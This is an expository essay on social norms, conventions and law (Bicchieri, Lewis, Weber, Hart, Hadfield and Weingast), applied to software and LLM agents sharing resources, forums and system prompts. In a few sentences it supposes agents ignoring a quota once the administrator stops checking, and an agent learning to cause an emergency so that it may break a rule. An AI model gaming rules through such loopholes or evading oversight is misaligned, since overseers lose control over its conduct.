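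Asking people whether they approve of a practice can't replace these questions. In Sudan in 2006, 89.3% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting, but only 23.7% supported it. In Burkina Faso the figures were 72.5% and 11.1%, and in Chad in 2004 they were 44.9% and 49.4%. The interviewers asked women for their own opinions, but not what they thought other women believed. The Sudanese figures would fit pluralistic ignorance about a social norm that most women privately dislike. They would also fit a practice that women know is unpopular but are forced into by others, or one so universal that nobody considers an alternative.

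### Customs and moral rules

A habit becomes a custom when many people have similar needs and meet them in the same way. Bicchieri's main example is open defecation, which an estimated 15% of the world's population practised when she wrote. Where water is scarce and there are no latrines, people relieve themselves outdoors. They know their neighbours do the same, but they would do it even if their neighbours didn't.

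Although the villagers' expectations of one another did nothing to sustain the old custom, they are necessary for replacing it. If only some villagers use a new latrine, the water stays dirty, and everybody is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. To keep the latrines in use, the villagers have to expect one another to use them and to think that everyone should, which makes latrine use a social norm.

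People follow a moral rule, like a custom, whatever others do, but they follow a moral rule out of conviction. Bicchieri describes two women who both say that a wife should not commit adultery. Anan thinks that affairs are always discovered and punished, while Dayo considers adultery a betrayal. Anan might easily change her mind if she learned that nobody would ever find out, but Dayo would not, so only Dayo's "should" expresses a moral rule.

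The excuses people accept also help distinguish social norms from moral rules. In her 2014 essay, Bicchieri observes that people accept "nobody else pays" as a reason for not paying one's dues, but few would accept a soldier's excuse that he murdered prisoners because his comrades did. If someone defends an unfair division of money by pointing out that others are unfair, fairness was a social norm for that person, even if they called it something else. Guilt is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. Bicchieri cites research by Dana, Weber and Kuang on people who may feel guilty about openly taking more than their share, yet give nothing when the other party will never know.

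"Whatever the others did" can't be taken quite literally, though. Bicchieri cites the testimonies of concentration camp survivors and SS officers as evidence that people can abandon even the rule against killing where murder is routine. Almost any moral rule will look conditional if the imagined circumstances are extreme enough. The question is more useful if it concerns ordinary lapses by others, and somebody has to judge how extreme the imagined circumstances should be.

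### Lewis's definition of convention

The philosopher David Lewis first defined conventions as equilibria of coordination games, in 1969. On his definition, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in almost every instance of the situation, and it is common knowledge that they hold. Applied to keeping right on the road, they are:

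1. Almost everyone conforms. Drivers do keep right.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all want to avoid collisions, and none of them cares much which side they use.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, on condition that almost everyone does. If traffic keeps right, I want the next driver to keep right as well.
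5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first regularity, that would work in the same way. If almost everyone kept left, I would want the next driver to keep left.

The definition repeats the word "almost" because a convention still exists when one drunk driver breaks it. Requiring that people want others to conform excludes many fashions, since a trendsetter doesn't particularly care whether people copy her. Requiring an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. It also excludes wearing winter coats, because going without one wouldn't keep anyone warm even if everyone did it.

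Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose all drivers keep right, but each wrongly believes that the others do so from blind habit and don't care whether everyone drives on the same side. Traffic would flow and all five conditions might hold, but there would be no convention in Lewis's sense, because the drivers don't know that the others also care about this.

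Bicchieri requires less. On her definition, people have a convention when enough of them expect enough others to conform, in a coordination game where each would lose by switching alone. Common knowledge may help explain how strangers first reach the same solution, but once the convention exists, each person needs only a prediction about the others. She doesn't require similar preferences either. If one friend prefers golf and the other opera, but both would rather be together than apart, they can have a convention of playing golf. Her version is easier to apply to software, since it would be hard to establish in any population that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

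### Why a convention enforces itself

Suppose that a large population has a convention of greeting strangers with a handshake. Someone who bows instead gets a payoff of 0 rather than 1, while each of the others loses so little that they hardly notice. In Bicchieri's version of this example, nobody bothers to punish the person who bows, and nobody needs to, because that person's own loss already discourages bowing. Similarly, a trader on a stock exchange floor who invents her own hand signals fails to sell her shares. Conventions can also change quickly if everyone's expectations change at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once everyone else had moved.

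Following a social norm usually means doing something people would rather not do at that moment, such as waiting, sharing or paying. If I am sure everyone else will pay their taxes, I can use the roads without paying mine. With a convention, knowing that everyone else will conform is enough reason for me to conform too.

Breaking a norm also tends to harm others, which gives them a reason to object. Bicchieri asks her students to imagine that someone pays the woman at the front of a cinema queue to let him in ahead of her. The students are outraged, because everyone behind her now has to wait behind one more person. If the buyer comes from the end of the line and swaps places with the woman, nobody is worse off. Many people dislike this deal too, but they usually don't feel they have a right to complain.

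Some norms, however, protect nobody. A family that delays a daughter's marriage mostly hurts its own prospects, yet the neighbours feel entitled to blame it. Bicchieri thinks such norms may have begun as descriptive norms and acquired a symbolic meaning over time.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

The prisoner's dilemma makes it possible to work out what a norm has to change. Suppose that two players face these payoffs when there is no norm:

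| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

As in the earlier version of the game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, here always by 1. A self-interested player therefore has no reason to cooperate, even after finding out that the other player is trustworthy.

Now suppose that there is a norm of cooperation and that both players have the expectations that go with it. Scoring Bicchieri's ranking of the outcomes from 4 (best) down to 1 (worst) gives:

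| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating now earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and cooperating is better when *p* is higher. At 60%, cooperating earns 2.8 and defecting earns 2.4, while at 40%, cooperating earns 2.2 and defecting earns 2.6.

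The new scores are only ranks. Mutual defection has risen from 2 to 3 because cheating has dropped below it, not because the players like it more. Other numbers in the same order give other thresholds, such as the 3/7 in the previous section.

Roughly, the belief that others think one should cooperate changes the payoffs, and the belief about what others will do determines *p*. This fits the common finding in repeated experiments that many people cooperate at first, but cooperation drops sharply once some players defect. If the norm had simply given people a taste for cooperating, other players' defections would matter less.

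*The Rules We Live By* gives a formula for the change in its appendix. A player's utility is her own payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the violator, where *k* measures how sensitive she is to the norm. In the first table, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. For a player with sensitivity *k*, the utility of cheating a cooperator is therefore 4 − 2*k* and the utility of being cheated is 1 − 2*k*, while mutual cooperation stays at 3 and mutual defection at 2. Cheating a cooperator is worse than cooperating with her when *k* is above one half.

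Such a player cooperates if *p* is at least (1 + 2*k*)/(4*k*). This threshold is 75% when *k* is 1 and 62.5% when *k* is 2, and it approaches 50% as *k* grows. Someone who cares more about the norm is more willing to cooperate with a stranger, but her threshold stays above 50% because she also minds more when the stranger cheats her. Bicchieri's own example uses slightly different payoffs. She puts the threshold there at one half, but her numbers give 5/7.

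### Disapproval, motives and absorbed rules

Stopping at a red light is a standard example of a convention, yet people insult those who run red lights. If breaking a convention also draws disapproval, it is less clear what separates conventions from social norms.

Bicchieri sharpens the problem with an example of a man and a woman who need a signalling code. She prefers Blue and he prefers Red, but both badly want to communicate, so they settle on Red, which gives her a payoff of 1 and him 2. If he carelessly switches to Blue, he gets 0 and she gets −1, because she gave up her favourite code for nothing. They therefore agree on a fine that lowers his payoff for switching from 0 to −2. On paper, this looks just like a norm backed by a sanction.

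She replies by asking which loss motivates the player. Without the fine, he would still get 2 for Red and 0 for Blue, so he would choose Red anyway. The fine only guards against carelessness, which is a risk because each player can count on the other's wish to communicate. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player without the norm gains by cheating.

This seems right for most driving, although the answer can vary with the occasion. A driver who stops at a red light in heavy traffic would do so even if nobody ever blamed drivers for running one. A driver who stops on an empty road at three in the morning has nobody to coordinate with and is presumably thinking of cameras, the law or what a passenger might say.

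Bicchieri also accepts that some conventions turn into social norms, particularly when breaches hurt other people. Suppose hunters who all wait for a stag get 2 each, a hunter who leaves to chase hares gets 1, and anyone still waiting then gets 0. With one partner who is 90% likely to stay, waiting is worth 1.8 on average. With ten such partners, the chance that all of them stay is about 35%, so waiting is worth only 0.7, less than chasing hares. A large group that wants stag therefore has good reason to start punishing deserters. Etiquette acquired its force differently, by becoming a sign of rank. In the thirteenth century, nobody was surprised if a peasant blew his nose in the tablecloth, but a nobleman who did so met with contempt.

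A separate dispute concerns the preferences that a norm is supposed to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Daniel Hausman criticised Bicchieri's account of them in 2008. Many economists also have a general reason for doubt, because they treat a preference as only a description of what someone chooses. On that view, saying that a norm gave a person a preference for cooperating just redescribes the fact that she cooperated, which she might equally have done out of kindness.

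Bicchieri answers that different motives lead to different choices in the right situation. A pure altruist goes on cooperating after hearing that the other player has defected. A benevolent person is harder to tell apart from someone who follows a norm, because both like mutual cooperation best. To separate them, Bicchieri proposes telling one player that the other will move next and must do the opposite of whatever the first player does. The first player then has to choose between defecting while the other cooperates and cooperating while the other defects. A benevolent person would accept the loss from cooperating if it wasn't too large, while someone who had cooperated only because of the norm would see no reason to. The test is only a proposal, but it shows that the claim about motives can be wrong, which a mere redescription couldn't be.

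Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, object that Bicchieri's account covers too few norms. They argue that people who have fully acquired a norm want to follow it for its own sake and to enforce it on others. Some people, for example, follow a rule that guests should bring wine to a dinner party. If a guest would bring a bottle even after everybody else had stopped, Bicchieri's questions would classify this as a habit or a moral rule, which seems an odd way to describe etiquette.

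The two approaches differ less than they seem to, and Kelly and Davis themselves consider them largely compatible. Following a rule for its own sake means following it for some reason other than avoiding punishment or gaining a reward. Bicchieri allows for that, since some people conform simply because they find others' expectations legitimate. She requires only that they would stop if the expectations went away. Kelly and Davis's point is still a useful warning, because a population may contain both followers who would stop and followers who have absorbed the rule, and the second group may do much of the enforcing.

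### Examples among software agents

The same questions apply to programs, as long as "prefer" means only what a program would choose. The following cases are invented, but a programmer could build something like each of them.

A warehouse robot has a habit if it learned by itself to approach shelves from the left and keeps doing so wherever it works. If all the robots in the building recharge when their batteries fall to 20%, because each would otherwise stop, they have a custom. Each would recharge at that level even if the others let their batteries run out. LLM agents that refuse to write threatening letters, even after learning that every other agent writes them, behave as if they had a moral rule, though calling it a moral rule assumes that they have something like convictions.

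Trading agents that copy last week's most profitable trader are following a descriptive norm. They would switch if that trader switched, and the trader gains nothing from being copied. Agents have a convention if they write the day before the month in a shared calendar because the other agents read dates that way. An agent that writes the month first ends up with meetings on the wrong day, but the agents would do just as well if they all wrote the month first.

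Suppose that agents share a limited amount of computing time, and each could finish sooner by taking more than its share. Each agent holds back as long as it expects the others to hold back and to think that it should too. One agent then learns that the others no longer think it should hold back, although they are still holding back themselves. If it starts to take more, and would also have done so on learning that the others had stopped holding back, it was following a social norm.

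## Separating unwritten norms from laws and programmed rules

Agents that share limited computing time may limit their use because of what they expect from one another, or because an administrator has set a written quota and suspends any agent that exceeds it. The usage logs could look the same in both cases. But the administrator can change the quota quickly, and the agents may ignore it once the administrator stops checking, while a social norm needs no administrator. To tell the two apart, we need to know what makes a rule a law, and the main accounts disagree about that.

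### Weber on who enforces a rule

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguishes conventions, laws and customs by how they are enforced. A system of rules is a convention if people who deviate are likely to meet fairly general disapproval with practical consequences. It is law if a group of people with special authority for the task is likely to compel obedience or punish disobedience. Weber's conventions are closer to social norms than to conventions in Lewis's sense. A custom has no outside sanction. For example, people in Weber's day ate much the same breakfast every morning, though nobody required them to.

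Weber classifies a rule as law or convention by who enforces it, not by how severe the punishment is. He observes that an informal boycott by one's own circle can be worse than any legal penalty, but it still belongs to convention because there are no judges, prosecutors or officials, and everyone who joins in acts "on his own authority". Even a friendly admonition counts as law if a specially designated group delivers it according to rules, as some religious sects did with sinners.

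Among Weber's borderline cases, an organised boycott counts as law if the group formally threatens it in advance. A clan that avenges its members only just qualifies, provided that rules govern how it conducts a feud. International law doesn't qualify if states have nothing to fear except disapproval and reprisals from the injured party. Turner and Factor (1990), in *The Disappearance of Tradition in Weber*, describe Weber's categories as ideal types, or abstract model cases, an approach they trace to Roman law. People who classify this way expect many real cases to fall between the types.

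Weber also noticed that people can take a rule into account while breaking it. A thief works in secret because of the criminal law. A man who fights a duel in secret follows a code of honour but also takes account of the law against duelling.

Besides enforcement, Hechter and Opp distinguish legal norms from social norms by their origin and precision. People create legal norms by design, usually after deliberation, and write them down precisely. Social norms often arise spontaneously, so their origin is uncertain, and because they are unwritten, it is often unclear exactly what they require. A formal norm, of which law is the main example, is a rule that someone made on purpose, usually in writing, and that designated officials or systems enforce.

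These features don't always occur together. Flatmates who agree on a washing-up rota have designed a rule, but they may never write it down, and they enforce it themselves. *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms* (Detel, 2008) describes a theory by the philosopher Raimo Tuomela in which rules rest on an agreement, as the rota does, while proper social norms rest only on what the members of a group mutually believe.

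### Hart on rules, habits and legal systems

Enforcement alone doesn't make a demand an obligation, because a robber enforces demands too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses this case in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. A man who handed over his money at gunpoint was obliged to do it, but we wouldn't say he had an obligation to.

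Some earlier theorists, including John Austin, had defined an obligation as the likelihood of suffering for disobedience. Hart replies that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and nobody will catch him. More basically, he objects that people treat breaking a rule as a reason to punish someone, not just as a sign that punishment will follow.

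People have a habit if they merely behave alike. They have a rule if they also treat the behaviour as a standard, which they teach and use to criticise themselves and others. According to Detel, Hart thinks that a group has a social norm when its members

1. regularly conform to a pattern;
2. regard it as a standard for judging behaviour correct or incorrect;
3. believe that they ought to conform;
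4. believe that they are justified in pressing one another to conform; and
5. typically do press those who deviate.

Hart's account is stricter than Bicchieri's definition in one respect. In the office where twenty people stay late only because each wrongly thinks the others approve of it, nobody believes they ought to stay, so Hart would find no norm there.

Hart uses the term "internal point of view" for the attitude of people who accept a rule and guide their conduct by it. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, an outside observer can learn that a red light is a sign that people will stop, but those who accept the rule see it as a reason to stop. A program that only has to predict traffic can treat the light just as a sign.

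Hart doesn't make officials essential to law either. If breaches are usually met with physical punishment, he is inclined to speak of a rudimentary form of law, even when the community at large carries out the punishment. In his terms, a developed legal system has both primary rules, which tell people what to do, and secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists three types of secondary rule: a rule of recognition identifies the group's valid rules, a rule of change allows people to add, remove or modify them, and a rule of adjudication sets out how to determine whether someone has broken one.

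Suppose villagers have an unwritten rule against grazing more than five sheep per household on the common. If someone brings five sheep and a goat, nobody has the authority to say whether this breaks the rule. In a dry year, nobody can lower the limit to four without persuading everyone. The villagers then agree that the valid rules are those in a book at the inn, that a yearly meeting can amend the book by majority vote, and that three elders decide disputes. They now have all three types of secondary rule, and their grazing limit belongs to a small legal system.

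But if the elders and everyone else stopped consulting the book, nothing written in it could make it binding again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* explains that, for Hart, the secondary rules are legal only because officials embrace them as worth following. So even a written legal system depends on something that looks a lot like an unwritten norm among its officials.

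### Law without a police force

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ancient Athens had a significant degree of legal order without a specialised enforcement agency. Their other examples are medieval Iceland and gold-rush California before it had a state government. If they are right, law doesn't require Weber's designated enforcement staff.

They look instead at where a community's evaluations of behaviour come from. In a legal order, an identifiable person or organisation supplies these evaluations by publicly classifying conduct as lawful or unlawful, though ordinary people can do all of the punishing. This idea of classification is borrowed from machine learning, where a classifier sorts data into categories, as a spam filter does with e-mail.

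Their model has one seller and two buyers. In each period the seller can do something that benefits him at a buyer's expense, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to trade in the next period. Suppose the seller gains 3 by cheating and loses 2 for each buyer who refuses to trade. One boycott doesn't deter him, but two do, because he loses 4. However, the buyers have different private views about what counts as cheating and can't consult each other. If a public institution labels each act as a breach or not, they can boycott on the same occasions.

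The buyer also loses something by boycotting, and she may have to boycott when only the other buyer was cheated. Suppose she loses 2 by boycotting, and deterring every act she minds would be worth 4 to her in the future. If the institution's labels cover a share *s* of those acts, deterrence is worth 4*s* to her. She therefore has reason to join only if *s* is above one half and she expects the other buyer to join too.

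Hadfield and Weingast use this model to explain why legal systems have some of the features that philosophers associate with law. The labels have to be public, clear, stable and free of contradictions, or one buyer can't be confident that the other will reach the same verdict. Someone also has to make the final decision in doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. But the institution has to serve only the people whose help it needs to carry out punishments, and it can neglect everyone else's interests.

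The model shows only that law can work without official enforcers. It also assumes that both buyers see everything the seller does, which would rarely be true in a city. Still, it captures a difference that Weber's criterion misses. An institution whose labels people follow can change their behaviour by changing a label, while nobody has that power over a purely informal norm.

### Customary law

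The Tswana of southern Africa have *melao*, rules that a chief pronounces, and *mekgwa*, norms that have become law through long use. The anthropologists John Comaroff and Simon Roberts found that people seldom sorted their norms into categories like these. Contradictory norms coexisted, and people in a dispute could appeal to whichever suited them.

Like social norms, the *mekgwa* grew out of practice. They are also law by Weber's criterion if chiefs and headmen enforce them. For Hadfield and Weingast, the contradictions would count against calling them law, because two people who consult the same norms may reach different verdicts. The philosopher John Hund relied on Hart in criticising Comaroff and Roberts. He argued that the Tswana have real rules, since people treat them as standards, but that in some sections of their society the secondary rules are so undeveloped that politics and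 personal preference help to decide what the law is.

Even the rules a chief proclaims depend on popular support. A chief who wants a new law discusses it with advisers, then with the headmen and finally with a public assembly. The chief may proclaim it over the assembly's objections, but it will then probably go unenforced.

A rule can be a social norm and a law at the same time. For example, villagers may follow a rule because of what they expect from one another, while a headman also fines those who break it. So it helps to ask separately who made the rule, who enforces it, and whether people would still follow it if their expectations of one another changed.

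### Designed laws for robots

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses this project as an example and proposes giving all the programmers a few "social laws" in advance. One programmer could not reasonably be expected to control all the robots, but if the robots had to negotiate whenever their paths crossed, they might end up negotiating at every step.

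Formally, a social law is a set of constraints. Each constraint pairs an action with a condition under which an agent may not take that action. In a corridor with an east lane and a west lane, a law of keeping right needs two:

- (drive north, the robot is in the west lane)
- (drive south, the robot is in the east lane)

A head-on collision would require one robot to drive north and another south in the same lane, and the constraints prevent this in both lanes. The robots don't need to see or signal each other.

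A law can also restrict agents too much. The first traffic law in the paper sends all robots around a square grid on a single loop that passes through every square. They never collide, but on a 10-by-10 grid a robot needs 99 moves to reach the square just behind it. For robots that can detect their neighbours, Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a looser law with one-way streets and first-come, first-served junctions. Under this law, on a large *n*-by-*n* grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take *n* steps without other traffic takes about 3*n* steps at most.

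People design programmed rules and write them down, as they do with laws, but nobody enforces them. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every programmer will obey. If there is a convention, it exists among the programmers, each of whom makes a robot keep right because the others will do the same. The robot's own behavior doesn't depend on other robots, since it would keep right even if it were alone in the building.

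### Preventing violations and punishing them

Assuming that agents will obey is riskier when they can gain by disobeying. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of enforcement. "Regimented" enforcement prevents agents from violating a norm, while "regulated" enforcement lets them violate it but imposes consequences. A ticket barrier at a station is an example of regimented enforcement because it stops passengers from boarding without paying. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a regulated version, in which passengers without a ticket owe a fine and a guard throws them off the train if they refuse to pay it.

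Suppose a train ticket costs 5 and the fine for riding without one is 50. If guards catch 8% of fare dodgers, dodging costs 4 on average, so a passenger who cares only about money won't buy a ticket. If they catch 12%, dodging costs 6, and the same passenger buys a ticket. People who buy one when the rate is 8% must have some other reason, which could be a social norm. If a barrier keeps out anyone without a ticket, everyone on the platform has paid, and we can't tell who would have paid without it.

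Prevention has practical drawbacks too. *Governing Governance* points out that agents should sometimes break a rule, for example by driving above the speed limit in an emergency. A device that capped the car's speed would make this impossible.

### Writing rules in logic

A program that has to reason about violations needs to represent what ought to happen separately from what does happen. The constraints of Shoham and Tennenholtz can't do this, because in their model a forbidden action has no outcome at all. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, uses three operators: **O***p* means that *p* is obligatory, **P***p* that it is permitted, and **F***p* that it is forbidden. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the standard relations between them, where ¬ means "not":

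- **F***p* is equivalent to **O**¬*p*. Forbidding something is the same as requiring that it not happen.
- **P***p* is equivalent to ¬**O**¬*p*. Something is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it.

A vertical bar introduces a condition. The rule about train tickets becomes **O**(*pay* | *board*), and half of the keep-right rule becomes **F**(*drive north* | *west lane*). Exceptions are written as permissions, so a speed limit might combine **F**(*speed*) with **P**(*speed* | *emergency*). In Alcaraz's terminology, an ambulance driver who speeds in an emergency doesn't comply with the limit but doesn't violate it either. Exceptions can create loopholes, since an agent might learn to cause an emergency so that it's allowed to speed. Alcaraz studies this as norm avoidance.

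Some rules define what an act counts as. In one of Alcaraz's examples, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. A prohibition on stealing then applies to the act. Such rules serve the same function as the public labels in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

But the notation represents only a rule's content, so **F**(*spam*) could stand for a statute, a social norm, or a line of code known only to its programmer.

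### Protocols, prompts, platform rules and constitutions

A communication protocol fixes the format in which programs exchange messages. Other programs usually can't read a message in the wrong format, so deviating is self-defeating even if nobody disapproves. Developers who adopt a protocol because others use it are following a convention in Lewis's sense. For a program that can't produce any other format, the protocol is just a built-in constraint. A protocol becomes law only if somebody has the authority to punish misuse, for example by cutting off access.

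A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before it handles any requests. Suppose the system prompts of fifty agents all contain the line "Reply within one minute". Somebody wrote this rule on purpose, but it isn't enforced if nobody reacts to late replies. If the prompts are private, the rule also isn't public in the way Hadfield and Weingast require, because no agent can tell whether the other 49 received it. The operator has then given fifty separate orders rather than made a law.

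A social norm could still grow out of instructions in a prompt. The agents might begin to reproach one another for late replies. If they kept replying quickly after the operator deleted the line requiring it, because they expected this of each other, the norm would have originated in the prompt. A prompt may also restate an outside law. Bădică and colleagues report that developers often write an agent's role description by hand when the application must comply with regulations.

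The published rules of an online platform are a clear example of formal norms, because a company writes them and moderators apply them. Many platforms also have procedures for appeals and amendments, which are secondary rules in Hart's sense. Weber counts the rules of a private association as law just as much as those of a state or church. For him, a rule's validity depends on how likely people are to take it into account when they act, so a platform rule loses its validity if moderators and users all come to ignore it.

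Some AI developers publish a document, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how their model should behave, and use it in training. It looks like a law because it is written, it is public, and an identifiable body can amend it. It may also work a bit like a law during training, if a designated system scores the model's answers against the document and the scores are used to change the model. After training, however, the model's behaviour comes from what it has learned, whether or not anyone is ready to punish departures from the text.

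If copies of such a model behave alike only because of their shared training, they don't have a social norm. The document may matter more as a norm for people, since employees and the public can hold the company to it when the model doesn't follow it.

### Downvotes and suspensions

There have been complaints about spam on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Suppose a similar forum has 200 LLM agents and hides a post after five downvotes. A spam post would reach all 200 agents if none of them downvoted it. If each reader had a 10% chance of downvoting it, the post would reach about 50 readers on average before the forum hid it.

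If nobody appointed the downvoters, the rule against spam is a convention by Weber's criterion. Whether it is also a social norm depends on the agents' reasons. If each agent downvotes spam only because it rates such posts as useless, and would do so whatever the others did, the agents share a custom of downvoting. The rule against spam is a social norm only if agents that could gain by spamming refrain from it because of what they expect from one another.

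Suppose the platform runs a moderator program that, under a published rule, suspends for a day any account that posts the same link more than three times in an hour. Weber wrote about groups of people, but the program has the same kind of designated role, so it seems reasonable to call this law. It would still be law if the program only sent a polite warning, as the sects did when they admonished sinners. Accounts that regularly post a link three times in an hour and then stop are probably responding to the rule, even if they have no objection to spam.

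Deciding what counts as spam and punishing it are separate jobs, and the accounts of law disagree when different parties do them:

| | Other agents punish spammers | The moderator punishes spammers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents judge for themselves what is spam** | Not law on either account, but possibly a social norm | Law for Weber, but not for Hadfield and Weingast |
| **The moderator publishes what counts as spam** | Law for Hadfield and Weingast, but a convention for Weber | Law on both accounts |

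A moderator that cannot suspend accounts might publish a daily list of what it considers spam, and the agents might downvote whatever is on it. If the moderator added copied product reviews one morning, and agents that had always tolerated them were downvoting them by the afternoon, the list would be working as law in Hadfield and Weingast's sense.

The downvoters may also be less independent than they look. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that agents monitor one another only if their programmers build the monitoring in. If the platform put "downvote spam" into all 200 system prompts, the agents are in effect moderators acting on the platform's authority. If 200 unrelated owners set up their agents without any such instruction, the same downvotes are much better evidence of a norm, although the agents might still downvote spam because they run on the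 same model. An investigator can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone, and also needs to see the prompts and know which models the agents run on.

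## Deciding what agents must be capable of to have norms

An investigator who has the votes, the prompts and the names of the models may still doubt that programs can have norms. Some scholars think that only creatures with a certain psychology can have them. Hart, for example, requires people to accept a rule as well as obey it, which he calls taking the internal point of view. Other scholars define norms by how a group behaves and leave what goes on inside its members for later.

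### Accounts that require a psychology

Bicchieri's definition requires beliefs about what other people believe. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, instead require that people be motivated to follow norms as ends in themselves. On their account, people also typically feel anger or blame towards anyone who breaks a norm, whether or not a law backs it. To explain this, they propose that humans are born with two mechanisms. One detects cues that a norm exists in the local community and infers what it requires. The other stores the rule, identifies violations, and produces the motivation to comply and to punish.

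Some of their evidence comes from an experiment Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. The 240 participants played in groups of four, and each player started every round with 20 units of money. Every unit a player invested in a joint project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the investor lost 0.6. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 units, but a player who kept all 20 while the others invested everything finished with 44. In one version of the game, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. The groups changed after every round and the players were anonymous, so a punisher couldn't profit later from the other player's better behaviour. Even so, 84.3% of players punished somebody at least once in six rounds.

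Laboratory experiments are good evidence that people will pay to punish, but punishment may not be central to norms elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reports that people who record how they respond to violations in daily life rarely mention confronting anyone. They are more likely to gossip about the offender or avoid them. If gossip can sustain human norms, it would be unreasonable to require software agents to punish one another at a loss to themselves in order to count as having norms.

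In *The moral psychology of obligation*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2020) explains obligation through cooperation. He observes that a sense of obligation has a demanding, almost coercive force, which he attributes to shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal together as a "we". Suppose two people are carrying a piano upstairs and one wants to stop. She is under pressure from the weight of the piano and also from the joint project, because she and her partner depend on each other. Tomasello describes the pressure from the project as pressure that "we" put on "me" to live up to our shared expectations. People then extend the same attitude to their whole cultural group. Tomasello thinks that only humans have shared intentionality, and so that other animals don't have norms. To have norms on this account, a program would need to take part in a "we", and it is hard to say what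 would count as evidence that it did.

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied artificial agents in the 1990s, held that for agents to have norms, a programmer would have to build them to recognise a norm as a norm. An agent has to represent the rule as something required of agents like itself, and not just as a fact about what usually happens or as one more of its own goals. Only then can it decide whether to comply. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots would fail this requirement, because the rule about keeping right removes some of their options. A robot that could drive on the left, recognised that it wasn't supposed to, and sometimes did so in an emergency would come much closer to meeting it.

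### What these accounts may miss

These authors disagree about which capacity is essential, so evidence that satisfies one may be irrelevant to another. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), describe how this disagreement has stalled the debate about whether animals have norms. Researchers could try to show that chimpanzees follow rules they represent in their minds, but theorists who think norms depend on feelings don't require such representations, and those who require shared intentions would want more.

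A strict requirement can also exclude some humans. Bicchieri's account requires the ability to attribute beliefs to others, which most developmental psychologists think emerges only at about age four and a half, according to *Human and nonhuman norms*. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on children who enforced norms at two and a half. Either these children were enforcing something other than norms, or people can take part in a norm without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

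Westra and Andrews mention that many readers treat Bicchieri's model as a rational reconstruction, an account of the reasons that would justify what people do, rather than a literal description of their thoughts. On that reading, it's enough that someone's behaviour changes in the right way when they learn what others do and approve of. An experimenter can test this on a program without settling whether the program has beliefs.

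A search for human capacities is more likely to miss norms in machines than in children, who will grow up to have an ordinary human psychology. Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that language models produce behaviour so differently from people that human and machine norm psychology may overlap little or not at all. If so, agents could sustain norms without the capacities people use. The risk of missing norms is smaller for researchers who build their agents by hand, because they know which mechanisms they put in.

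### Defining norms by what a group does

Westra and Andrews propose starting with the group. They use the term "normative regularity" for behaviour that is common in a community and socially maintained, meaning that other members respond to conformity or deviance in ways that encourage conformity. Animals that gather at the only watering hole in a dry season don't have a normative regularity, because they would go there whether or not the others reacted.

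The definition allows for very simple participants. Someone who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks may get jostled, find this unpleasant, and start walking. They don't have to form any idea of a rule or wonder what the other passengers think. The responses can also be positive, such as praise or a warmer welcome. If everyone conforms, there may be no responses at all, so Westra and Andrews ask what would happen if somebody deviated.

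Even so, a local tradition is not enough to meet the definition. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with stone tools while their immediate neighbours use wooden ones. Females who move to a new group adopt its tools, even if these are less efficient than their old ones. This resembles conforming to a norm, but it is only a tradition if the others ignore which tools a newcomer uses. *Human and nonhuman norms* points out that in cases like this there is generally no information about what happens to an animal that doesn't switch.

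Anagnou and Salge, whose paper appeared in November 2026, extend the idea to machines and break social maintenance down into three conditions that an experimenter can check:

- **Interaction.** Agents must be able to affect one another, in both directions. An observer can measure how much one agent's actions reveal about another's. An experimenter who can intervene can change what one agent does and see whether the others respond.
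- **A stake.** There must be something that an agent acts as if it cares about, which means that it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened.
- **Means to affect the stake.** Agents must be able to reward or punish one another by acting on what each has at stake.

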